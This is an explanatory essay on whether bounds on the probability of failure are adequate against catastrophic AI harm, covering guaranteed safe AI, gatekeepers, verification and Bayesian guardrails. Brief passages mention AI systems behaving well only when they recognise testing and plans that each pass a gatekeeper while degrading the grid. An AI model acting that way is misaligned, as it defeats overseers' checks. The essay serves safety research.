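# Are bounds on the probability of failure adequate against catastrophic AI harm?

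## What a bound on the probability of failure claims

People who build dangerous machines can promise either that a disaster is very unlikely, with a chance below some stated number such as one in a million, or that it will not happen under any circumstances they have allowed for. Industry standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors already use bounds on likelihood, and *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than a hundred AI specialists discussed at a conference, includes work towards comparable assurances for AI. But an AI system that permanently escaped human control might leave nobody able to repair the damage. Is a chance below one in a million good enough for a harm like that, or must developers rule it out?

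The argument for accepting a bound on the probability of failure is largely that proving safety in every situation is infeasible. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) make this argument for robots and self-driving cars in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. The number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, methods that cover every situation are slow and over-cautious, and nobody has yet shown that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads. They propose that developers prove that the failure rate is below a threshold, then lower the threshold step by step. They consider this approach as reliable as a proof of safety in every situation, since both rest on proof. The reasoning is equally reliable, but the conclusions differ, because a system can meet the threshold and still fail in some rare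 situations.

The case for ruling failure out is based instead on the harm. If one occurrence is too many, people want proof that there will be none, and a proof that occurrences are rare doesn't establish that.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A *probability bound* is a statement that the probability of a defined failure, over a defined exposure, is at most a given number. He and colleagues write the target as

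$$E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)] < \theta$$

Here x is a scenario (a sequence of events), and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise. P gives the probability of each scenario, which depends on the behaviour of the system (φ) and of its environment (π). The left-hand side averages f over all scenarios. Because f is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the system fails. The threshold is θ.

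A *worst-case guarantee* is a statement that the failure occurs for no input and no behaviour of the environment that the model allows. For a computer program P, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) has the formula

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x \, \forall s \, \neg \mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

This means that for every input x and every step s, the program commits no violation. The statement includes no probabilities, so an input that might turn up once in a thousand years counts as much as one that turns up daily, and a single violation refutes the statement. A probability bound allows for rare failures, so only a pattern of failures or a fault in the reasoning behind the bound would discredit it.

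Several proposals treat the worst-case guarantee as the limiting case of a probability bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier may produce either a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper's scale of verification methods puts a proof that the probability is 0 on the same level as a bound above 0. *The Singapore Consensus* likewise lists formal verification as the special case of quantitative assurance that gives 100 per cent certainty under stated assumptions.

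An event can have probability 0 and still be possible. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) describes a random process with three states in which one endless cycle is possible at every step but has probability 0, because the chance of staying on it shrinks towards 0. The difference matters little for most safety claims. If failure means reaching a bad state, and the model moves between separate states in separate steps, then any route to the bad state is finite and has a probability above 0, so a failure probability of 0 means that no such route exists.

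Both kinds of guarantee hold relative to a *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment that the proof uses. "It cannot happen" therefore means "it cannot happen in the model". *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that risk remains even after a successful proof, because the definitions may fail to capture what people mean by safety and the program analyzed in the proof may not match the system in use.

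### What has to accompany the number

A bound on the probability of failure, such as "one in a million", is a definite claim only if whoever states it also names the failure, the exposure, the model and the confidence level.

How much protection a bound on the probability of failure offers can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Kwiatkowska and Parker give as a typical example a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the probability that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds. An airbag that opens after 0.03 seconds rightly counts as a failure under this definition. If failure were defined only as "fails to deploy", the same airbag might meet the limit even though it opens too late to protect anyone.

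Exposure is the amount of activity that the number covers, such as one action, one hour, one year or the lifetime of a system. He and colleagues cite limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. To work out how much stricter the aviation limit is, a reader would need to know how many items the robot handles in an hour. For self-driving cars they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. That phrase identifies the people at risk but gives no period, so a reader cannot tell whether the limit applies to a year or a lifetime.

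A road test shows how the bound depends on a model and a confidence level. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles in the same domain. A failure here is an event that requires the driver to intervene, and exposure is measured in miles. "The same domain" is a modelling assumption, which can become false even if the car doesn't change, because other motorists may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. The word "probably" stands in for an unstated confidence level.

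That word conceals a second probability, and people often run the two together. Let ε be the failure probability that appears in the bound, and δ the probability that the bound itself is wrong. A bound that someone has estimated from data then has the form

$$\Pr(\text{true failure probability} \leq \varepsilon) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The number ε describes the machine, while δ measures how often the method that produced the bound will draw an unrepresentative sample and return a figure that is too low. The confidence level is 1 − δ. Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning algorithms, has results of this form, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as guarantees that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance with at least a given probability. In the road test, a car whose true rate is exactly one failure per million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of completing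 the million miles without a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence that the true rate is much lower.

Suppose a developer reports ε = 10⁻⁶ with δ = 0.05. The method may produce a false bound one time in twenty, and a false bound doesn't limit how large the true failure probability could be. If someone trusts this bound only as far as the method's general record, the lowest upper limit they can put on the total chance of failure is ε + δ, or about 5 per cent. ε contributes almost nothing to that sum. From the same data, an analyst can also report a smaller ε by accepting a larger δ, so a bound reported without its δ is hard to compare with any other.

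Some bounds have no δ of this kind. In *probabilistic model checking*, software calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of a system. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, its advantage over random simulation is that the analysis is exhaustive, so it adds no sampling error. But engineers may have estimated the probabilities in the model from samples, and an exact calculation does not remove the uncertainty in those estimates.

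### Chance, ignorance and nondeterminism

A bound also depends on how its author treats things that nobody can predict. There are three kinds, and each requires different mathematics.

*Chance*, technically called aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that remains even when the process is well understood. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that accelerates under a fixed force. The car reaches a slightly different speed each time because of many small effects that no one can track. A probability distribution over speeds describes this variation well.

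*Ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, is a lack of knowledge about which model is right. Suppose the engineers know only that the same car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The car has one definite mass, which they could find by weighing it. Until they do, Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the values in between without further information about how likely each one is. Bayesian statisticians often have such information, or are willing to supply it as a prior, and then they include ignorance in the probabilities. The cautious alternative is to keep a set of models and compute the probability of failure under the one that makes failure most likely.

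*Nondeterminism* is a choice in a model to which the modeller assigns no probabilities, so a guarantee must hold for every option. It does not mean randomness here. Forejt and colleagues list the usual reasons for it: the system may interact with components whose behaviour is unknown, several processes may run in parallel in an order that nobody controls, or part of the system may be too complex to describe in detail. Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) adds security protocols that face an unknown attacker. An attacker's next move has no stable frequency that an engineer could measure and put into the model.

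Human behaviour is the most important example for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and easy to inspect, so they suggest using nondeterminism. The world model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. The modeller then has to include everything people might do, but doesn't have to predict what they will do.

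Ignorance and nondeterminism both lead to a search for the worst option in the calculations. But more measurements will narrow the range of the car's mass, while no amount of past data can settle what a free agent will choose tomorrow, and the agent may choose differently each time. Decision theorists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for any uncertainty for which no single probability distribution can be justified, so it can cover both.

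### One plant, three guarantees

A small invented example shows the effect on the final number. During one run of an industrial plant, a fault occurs with probability 0.001. The operator then tries to shut the plant down using either procedure A, which fails with probability 0.01, or procedure B, which fails with probability 0.10. A fault followed by a failed shutdown is a catastrophe.

If the operator picks each procedure half the time, the probability of a catastrophe in one run is

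$$0.001 \times (0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.10) = 5.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

If nobody can say how the operator chooses between the procedures, the analyst calculates the probability of catastrophe under each and uses the larger result as the bound. Procedure A gives 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ and procedure B gives 0.001 × 0.10 = 10⁻⁴, so the bound is 10⁻⁴. The claim that the plant never fails is false, because the probability of catastrophe is above 0 under either procedure.

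The average of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ depends on the crew as well as the plant. If a new crew uses procedure B in 80 per cent of cases, the true probability rises to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the old figure is wrong even though no component of the plant has changed. The bound of 10⁻⁴ holds for any crew, including one that decides by tossing a coin or one that wants the catastrophe to happen, as long as A and B are the only options. But it can be pessimistic. If the crew always uses A, the bound is ten times the true probability. A regulator with a limit of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per run would approve the plant based on the average but reject it based on the bound. A regulator who insists that catastrophe be impossible would reject it whatever the crew does.

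The 10⁻⁴ figure is a probability bound, not a worst-case guarantee, although engineers often call it the "worst-case probability". It assumes the operator makes the worst choice, but leaves the fault and the failed shutdown to chance. For a worst-case guarantee, the owners would have to redesign the plant so that a fault cannot lead to catastrophe. Removing shutdown failure from the model would also make "never fails" provable, but it would not make the neighbours any safer.

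Suppose the engineers in the same example are also unsure of the fault probability, and know only that it lies between 0.0005 and 0.002. With the worst fault probability and the worst procedure, the bound becomes 0.002 × 0.10 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Better records of past faults could lower this bound again, but the operator would still be free to choose B.

### The bound as a formula

Computer scientists write such bounds in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how likely events are over time. In the notation of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the bound for the plant is

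`P<=0.0001 [ F<=k "catastrophe" ]`

`P` introduces a statement about probability, and `<=0.0001` is the limit. The square brackets enclose the event. `F` means "eventually", and `<=k` restricts this to the next k steps of the model, which here make up one run. The word in quotation marks labels the set of states that count as a catastrophe. The formula therefore contains the failure, the exposure and the limit, but not the model PRISM evaluates it against or a confidence level. Without `<=k`, the same limit would apply to unlimited operation, which is a far stronger claim.

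If the model contains nondeterminism, the formula is true only if the limit holds under every policy (PRISM manual, *The P operator*). A policy is a complete rule for making the open choices. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) gives an equivalent test, in which an upper limit holds exactly when the maximum probability over all policies meets it. The formula above is therefore true of the plant with its fault probability of 0.001. It would be false if the limit were 0.00007, even though a crew that splits its choices evenly would keep the probability below that limit.

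The plant has only one open choice, so the maximum is easy to find. Where choices recur, the worst policy may be a sequence of actions that can't be identified by examining each action alone. In an example from Parker, tossing a coin immediately gives tails with probability 0.5. A different action gives tails with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the process to its start. Using that action once before the coin toss raises the probability of tails to 0.65, using it twice raises it to 0.755, and using it indefinitely raises it to 1. An analyst who compared the two actions in isolation would wrongly conclude that the probability of tails could not exceed 0.5.

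For models in which some probabilities are known only as intervals, PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes two searches, one over policies and one over the values the intervals allow. The user can therefore examine the operator's choice separately from the engineers' uncertainty about the fault probability.

### Repetition, and harm that cannot be undone

A bound for one run does not carry over unchanged to many. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, then the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

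$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For p = 10⁻⁴, a plant whose operators always use procedure B has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 runs, even though it looked safe for a day's work.

How bad a failure is depends on whether anyone can recover from it. *Catastrophic and irreversible harm* means harm on a very large scale with no recovery, so no one can learn by trial and error. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". This definition is a little weaker, since an unclear path may still exist.

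Ordinary engineering relies heavily on learning from failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. In the meantime, engineers had many collapsed bridges to study. Failures also expose bad bounds. If a fleet of cars with a promised rate of one crash per million miles has ten crashes in its first million, the regulator learns that the model was wrong or that the sample behind the bound was unlucky, and can respond. When the first failure is irreversible, this information comes too late to be useful.

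Compensation also can't make up for an irrecoverable harm, and there may be no one left to pay or receive it. By contrast, a carmaker can insure against crashes and pay the injured, which is partly why societies accept a residual risk on the roads.

Over 10,000 runs with p = 10⁻⁴, the expected number of failures is one. The owner of a repairable machine can budget for one repair among a great many good runs. An irreversible failure ends the series, so the relevant figure is the 63 per cent chance that the series ends early. The definitions alone cannot settle whether this calls for a stricter decision rule than expected loss. Irreversibility does matter for the plan of He and colleagues to begin with an achievable threshold and tighten it over time. The plan suits cars, because society survives the crashes that the early threshold permits. With an irreversible harm, a failure under the early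 threshold would leave nobody able to tighten it.

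## Guaranteed safe AI: from absolute proof to quantified risk

If nobody could recover from the first failure, the obvious precaution is to prove beforehand that no failure can happen. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes such proofs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Three months later, Tegmark (2023) said in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that the harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics", because trying to avoid it is not enough against a superintelligent opponent.

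### The case for absolute proof

The proposal is built from *provably compliant systems*, which are hardware, software or social arrangements that provably meet a formal specification. Programs would carry a proof that they obey stated rules, and chips would run only programs with a valid proof. Secure chips in DNA synthesis machines, drones and data centres would check each action against a specification before it took effect. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use AGI to release a deadly virus. The molecule-design AI would output only designs that are provably safe for people, and neither the synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

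The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would write the specification, with some help from AI, and keep control of the checker, while an AI wrote the program and its proof. Nobody would have to trust that AI or follow its reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about language models, which often invent things. If a model invents an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

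A harder requirement is that the deployed program should generally not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. Researchers would have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI can already write programs together with proofs, succeeding 82 per cent of the time in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Those programs start from a written specification, but nobody has one covering everything a frontier model can do, so rewriting such a model as verified code is a much larger task.

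Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to AGI under human control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. Testing can't replace the proof, because an adversary can manipulate evidence and beliefs.

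For a finite system with a complete description, if no proof of safety exists, then a violation exists. But engineers who have failed to find a proof do not know that none exists, and the shortest one may be too long for any computer to write down. There may also be a violation that no one can find, and cryptography depends on this. Every digital lock has some key that opens it, so the claim that no input from a stranger will open it is false. The lock is still safe in practice, since a random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure chips would rely on cryptographic signatures, so even their absolute version of guaranteed safety contains a probability bound.

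They themselves allow for such bounds. Their list of research problems includes verification tools that could prove that undesirable outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits", and methods for bounding the error when engineers treat a physical device as if it were a computation.

### What worst-case proofs cover today

The standard example of a worst-case guarantee for real software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The original 2009 proof shows that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel prescribes, which also rules out crashes. It assumes that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware work correctly.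 It does not show that programs running on the kernel are safe, or that the specification describes what users need.

Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 have since withstood sustained attacks by expert teams. The attacks were part of HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, and targeted real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the method required 23 lines of proof for each line of code, which made it too expensive for most software.

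AI has changed how much work formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the procedure. The researchers converted existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines.

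Fuzzing tests a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every case. A fuzzer may run billions of inputs, but the number of possible 64-megabyte files has more than a hundred million digits. While constructing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some had gone unnoticed for years. These bugs are good evidence that software with a long clean record in testing can still contain a failure that an attacker could trigger at will.

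The guarantee is still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that it covers 239 test entry points, small programs that feed inputs to the libraries. The proofs establish that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code), so a library that always returned the wrong answer could pass. The test programs run on a single thread, so the proofs don't cover applications that call the same library from several threads at once. They also don't cover applications that use functions the tests never reach. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type of chip that few desktop computers use.

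Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof of how a Linux process behaves when running one program from start to finish on the more common x86 architecture. Both projects verify the compiled machine code, so unlike the original seL4 proof, neither has to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

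All of these proofs concern digital objects with precise specifications. To prove that a program never crashes, a verifier can treat the outside world as an arbitrary string of bytes, without a theory of where the bytes came from. But the safety of an action in a power grid or a biology laboratory depends on how machines, weather and people respond to it. Equipment also breaks at random, as in the plant example.

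### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of designs meant to cover such cases. The safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier uses the world model to work out the consequences of the AI system, or of one of its outputs, and checks them against the specification. Developers may use a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications.

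Their Definition 3.1 allows an asymptotic guarantee as well as absolute proofs and sound probability bounds. For an asymptotic guarantee, the verifier runs a computation whose estimate of the probability of a violation is certain to approach the correct value if it runs for long enough.

For a set W of world models and a proposed output a, a sound bound has the form

$$\sup_{w \in W} \Pr\nolimits_w(\text{violation} \mid a) \leq \varepsilon$$

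The left-hand side is the highest probability of a violation under any model in the set W. If some choices in the model have no probabilities, W contains a separate model for each way of making those choices.

One way to prove such a bound is to find a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to discover but easy to check. Suppose that a disturbance pushes the pressure in a vessel one unit above normal. At each step the pressure then rises by one unit with probability 1/3 or falls by one unit with probability 2/3. The episode ends if the pressure returns to normal, and the vessel bursts if it reaches 20 units above normal. A suitable certificate gives each pressure level i the score

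$$V(i) = 2^{\,i-20}$$

The score is never negative, it equals 1 at the bursting point, and on average it does not increase from one step to the next. A rise doubles it and a fall halves it, so the average change is a factor of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. This makes the score a supermartingale, and by a standard theorem the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, which here is 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The exact probability of a burst is about half of that, so the bound is true but somewhat pessimistic.

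Real systems have too many states for anyone to guess a formula like this, so Ammann puts hope in neural certificates. Engineers train a small network to supply the scores, and a separate program checks that the scores obey the rules. No one has to trust the network, because a bad set of scores fails the check.

### Why the verifier has to reach level 8

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee. The next levels cover various kinds of testing, and levels 6 and 7 cover methods with an asymptotic guarantee. Sound bounds begin at level 8, and the top of the scale requires the most rigorous proofs. Their definition admits asymptotic guarantees, but they want verifiers to reach level 8 or above.

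Testing falls short partly because of adversaries. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and that an AI system may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

An asymptotic method's estimate is correct eventually, but it may still be wrong when somebody has to stop the computation and decide. Suppose a program searches for ways a plant could fail and adds up their probabilities. After a week, it has found failures with a total probability of 10⁻⁷ but has not yet found one with probability 10⁻³. Its estimate is too low by a factor of about 10,000, and the engineers can't tell this from the output. A sound method starts with an upper bound of 1 and lowers it only as it rules possibilities out. If the engineers stop it early, the bound may be too high to be useful, such as 0.2, but it will still be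 true relative to the model. When a harm can't be undone, it is much better to keep a safe system switched off by mistake than to run an unsafe one.

The other two components, world models and specifications, have their own scales. The lowest level for world models has no explicit model, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels use causal models that human experts have audited, and levels near the top use models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The scale for specifications also starts with none, then moves up through human judgements and models trained on them towards explicit formal statements that people can read and dispute.

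A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. If nobody can inspect a simulator, even a flawless level-10 proof about it is a proof about something unknown. Developers who report only how rigorous their verifier is therefore leave out most of what a regulator needs to know.

### A gatekeeper at work

The *gatekeeper* lets an AI's output take effect only if the verifier accepts it. The AI can be as powerful and opaque as its developers like, since it can't act directly.

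In an invented case, an AI proposes how to run a regional power grid for the next hour, and the harm to avoid is a blackout. Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Here, a plan may raise the probability of a blackout during that hour by at most 10⁻⁶ compared with leaving all the settings alone. Demand may be low or high, and the model assigns no probability to either, so the limit must hold in both cases. The AI submits plan A and later plan B, each with a certificate for the following figures.

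| Demand | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| High | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The gatekeeper blocks plan A. If demand is high, the plan adds 10⁻⁵ to the probability of a blackout, which is ten times the limit. An analyst who assumed that low and high demand were equally likely would have approved it, because the average probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵ with or without the plan. Plan B adds no risk when demand is low and reduces it when demand is high, so the gatekeeper sends it to the grid's control system.

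Plan B passes even though a blackout under high demand has a probability 60 times the limit. Under a relative specification, the AI is not responsible for danger that already existed. An absolute limit of 10⁻⁶ would block every plan in the table, including the one that makes the grid safer. Doing nothing would also exceed that limit, so no option would be acceptable.

The specification could also be stricter about what counts as harm. Suppose that under high demand plan B prevents blackouts that had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and causes new ones with a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The total probability of a blackout still falls from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. But if the limit applies only to blackouts that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, plan B exceeds it by a factor of ten. The choice between the two versions is partly moral, like deciding whether a doctor may give a treatment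 that saves more patients than it kills. People have to make this choice and set the limit before the verifier can begin.

### Short horizons and a backup controller

The plan covers one hour because predictions get worse and verification gets harder over longer periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a finite period. When that period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for another period.

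Safety is easier to prove over short periods, but the risks add up over many plans, as they do over many runs of a plant. If each hourly plan carries a risk of 10⁻⁶, the risk over a year is almost 0.9 per cent. Keeping the yearly risk below one in a million would require an hourly limit of about 10⁻¹⁰. For an irreversible harm, what matters is the total risk over the whole time the system is in use, however short the period each proof covers.

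A short horizon can also hide later harm. An AI could drain all the grid's batteries to keep it stable for an hour. The blackout would come in the second hour, and by then the empty batteries would be part of the "do nothing" baseline. A series of plans could each pass the gatekeeper while the grid became steadily more fragile.

A backup controller, a simpler and more cautious system that engineers can verify thoroughly, partly addresses both difficulties. The verifier then has to show that the backup could still bring the grid to safety after the next step or two, rather than that the AI's plans are safe indefinitely. If a plan would put the grid in a state the backup couldn't recover from, the backup takes over before the AI can carry it out. For example, a plan to drain the batteries would fail the check if the backup needed them.

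Ammann describes certifying the main controller, a monitor and the backup as one combined system. The monitor compares incoming observations with the world model and looks for signs that the model no longer fits. A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor because the proof provides no way to detect when the world has departed from the model.

This arrangement suits systems that have a safe state and enough time to reach it. An industrial process, for example, can usually slow down or stop. But if an AI outputs the recipe for a pathogen, the harm may be irreversible once someone reads it, and switching to a backup controller would not help. Safety therefore depends on checking such outputs before release.

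### What became of the plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. The programme's original goals, set out in a thesis from early 2024, were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees and, by doing so, to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

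ARIA's new thesis, from May 2026, cancels the programme's technical area devoted to machine learning and moves the £18 million set aside for training models into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann, the programme's director, says the plan changed because frontier AI has progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA hopes to extend this work to hardware, energy, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in late 2027.

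Neither reason shows that the guarantees are impossible. The faster progress presumably means that general-purpose models can do work for which ARIA had planned to train specialized ones, and the proofs for 123 libraries a few months later are consistent with this. The lack of agreement is a political problem. Even a perfect gatekeeper can't protect people from a developer who doesn't install it, whereas verified software in a water plant helps protect the plant from any attacker, whoever built the AI.

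Probability bounds remain part of the programme. Its goals include a modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and specifications that limit the probability of harm. But its first applications are in software, where worst-case proofs already work, so they will provide less evidence about whether anyone can compute a trustworthy bound on the probability of a catastrophe that involves people and the physical world.

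Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people still have to trust will mainly be the specifications and the assumptions around them. People will have to audit these carefully, and part of the programme aims to help them. How much AI can help also depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, which Ammann lists as an open question. A model that helps write the specification has more influence over the result than one that only searches for a proof, because a proof checker can't detect whether a specification leaves out an important harm.

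The Singapore Consensus treats quantitative assurance for frontier models as a research goal, since existing methods cannot yet provide it. The library proofs do not change this, because they cover programs that Claude analysed and guarantee nothing about Claude's own behaviour.

### Closed domains and open ones

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that guarantees are feasible by pointing to closed domains that engineers understand well, such as software, power grids and supply chains, but the systems they say need guarantees include AIs that talk to millions of people and act in the open world. Nobody knows how to write a formal specification of a harmless conversation, or a model of human psychology that is conservative enough to be sound but precise enough to permit any conversation. If the method works only in closed domains, it leaves out many of the systems that made it seem urgent.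 Verified software would improve security, but an AI running on a secure computer could still be dangerous.

Supporters can reasonably answer part of this. A demand for certainty about the whole world overlooks the weaker guarantees that their definition allows, and they do not promise complete safety or a cure for every risk from AI. They intend the method for fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, and they exclude chatbots. The AI systems they have in mind could seriously help people planning large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics, which no world model would include. Such an AI would stay in containment and answer only well-specified questions. Many narrow applications could together cover much valuable work, and secure infrastructure would limit the damage that an uncontained AI could do.

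This answer makes the proposal more credible by narrowing it. The narrower proposal offers no prospect of a guarantee for an AI that gains power by persuading people, unless its developers keep it from talking to them. How much that matters depends on how much of AI's economic value lies in open-ended work. Companies already sell chatbots and general-purpose agents to the public, and few are likely to give them up voluntarily to adopt a safety method that excludes them.

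Another objection, specific to probability bounds, is that they provide little safety and are not much easier to prove than absolute guarantees. A guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen at most 1 per cent of the time is nearly worthless, because one pathogen may be enough to cause a catastrophe and malicious users will keep trying. Proving even that much might require almost as detailed a model of the machine and its surroundings as proving that it never makes one.

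The objection is convincing where failure depends on someone finding a flaw. If the machine's software accepts a forbidden sequence in some unusual format, a low average failure rate does not show whether an attacker will find that format. Engineers should aim for a worst-case guarantee here, and the library proofs suggest that they could get one. They could give the machine a list of approved sequences and prove that the software rejects everything else.

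The objection is much weaker where failure depends on chance. A stray particle can flip a bit in the machine's memory and turn a rejection into an approval, and no proof about the software rules this out. Engineers can add redundant circuits and show that the probability of such an error is below, say, 10⁻¹² per request, but they can't make it zero. So even with perfect software, the claim about the whole machine would be a probability bound.

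## Computing a harm bound when the true model of the world is unknown

Engineers can calculate how often a stray particle will corrupt a memory chip because physicists have a well-tested model of the process. But for much of what a powerful AI could do, several models fit the evidence and imply different levels of danger. A guaranteed safe design can check an action against a set of world models, but someone has to choose the set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses data to select the set, and proves limits on the probability of harm that apply even though nobody knows which model is true.

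The calculation would run inside a guardrail, a filter that estimates the risk of each action an AI proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that this check has to happen while the AI is in use because nobody can test every possible request beforehand, whereas judging the safety of one particular answer may be manageable.

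### A committee of theories

Suppose each member of a committee has a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is true, but nobody knows which. When an AI proposes an action, each member uses their own theory to calculate the probability of harm. If the committee adopts the highest answer, it can't underestimate the risk, because the correct answer is one of those it compared. If it averages the answers, the result could be far too low when the member with the true theory is in a minority.

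Some theories are more plausible than others, and if even the least plausible theory's prediction of harm were enough to rule out an action, no action would ever be approved. Bengio and colleagues therefore take account of each theory's *posterior*, its probability after the data are observed. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the theory's *prior* (its probability before any data) multiplied by the probability of the data under the theory.

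In a hypothetical case, an AI running a chemical plant proposes raising the pressure in a tank whose inner wall nobody can inspect. Three theories about the wall have not been ruled out.

| State of the wall | Posterior | Probability that the tank bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Worn | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Cracked | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.08 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.0169$$

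If the plant's limit is 0.02 per action, the AI may go ahead. For someone who accepts the posteriors, 0.0169 is the right probability to bet on. But if the wall is cracked, the action's risk is 30 times the limit. A bound on the true risk has to hold in that case too, unless a crack is improbable enough to ignore.

### Independent observations

The simpler theorem applies when the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, like repeated tosses of the same coin. Let τ be a theory and τ* the true theory. After t observations, pₜ(τ) is the posterior probability of τ, and hₜ(τ, x) is the probability of harm according to τ, where x describes the situation and the proposed action. The set of theories must be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theories must all make different predictions about the data, and the true theory must have a prior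 probability above 0. Under these conditions, a 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob implies that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1.

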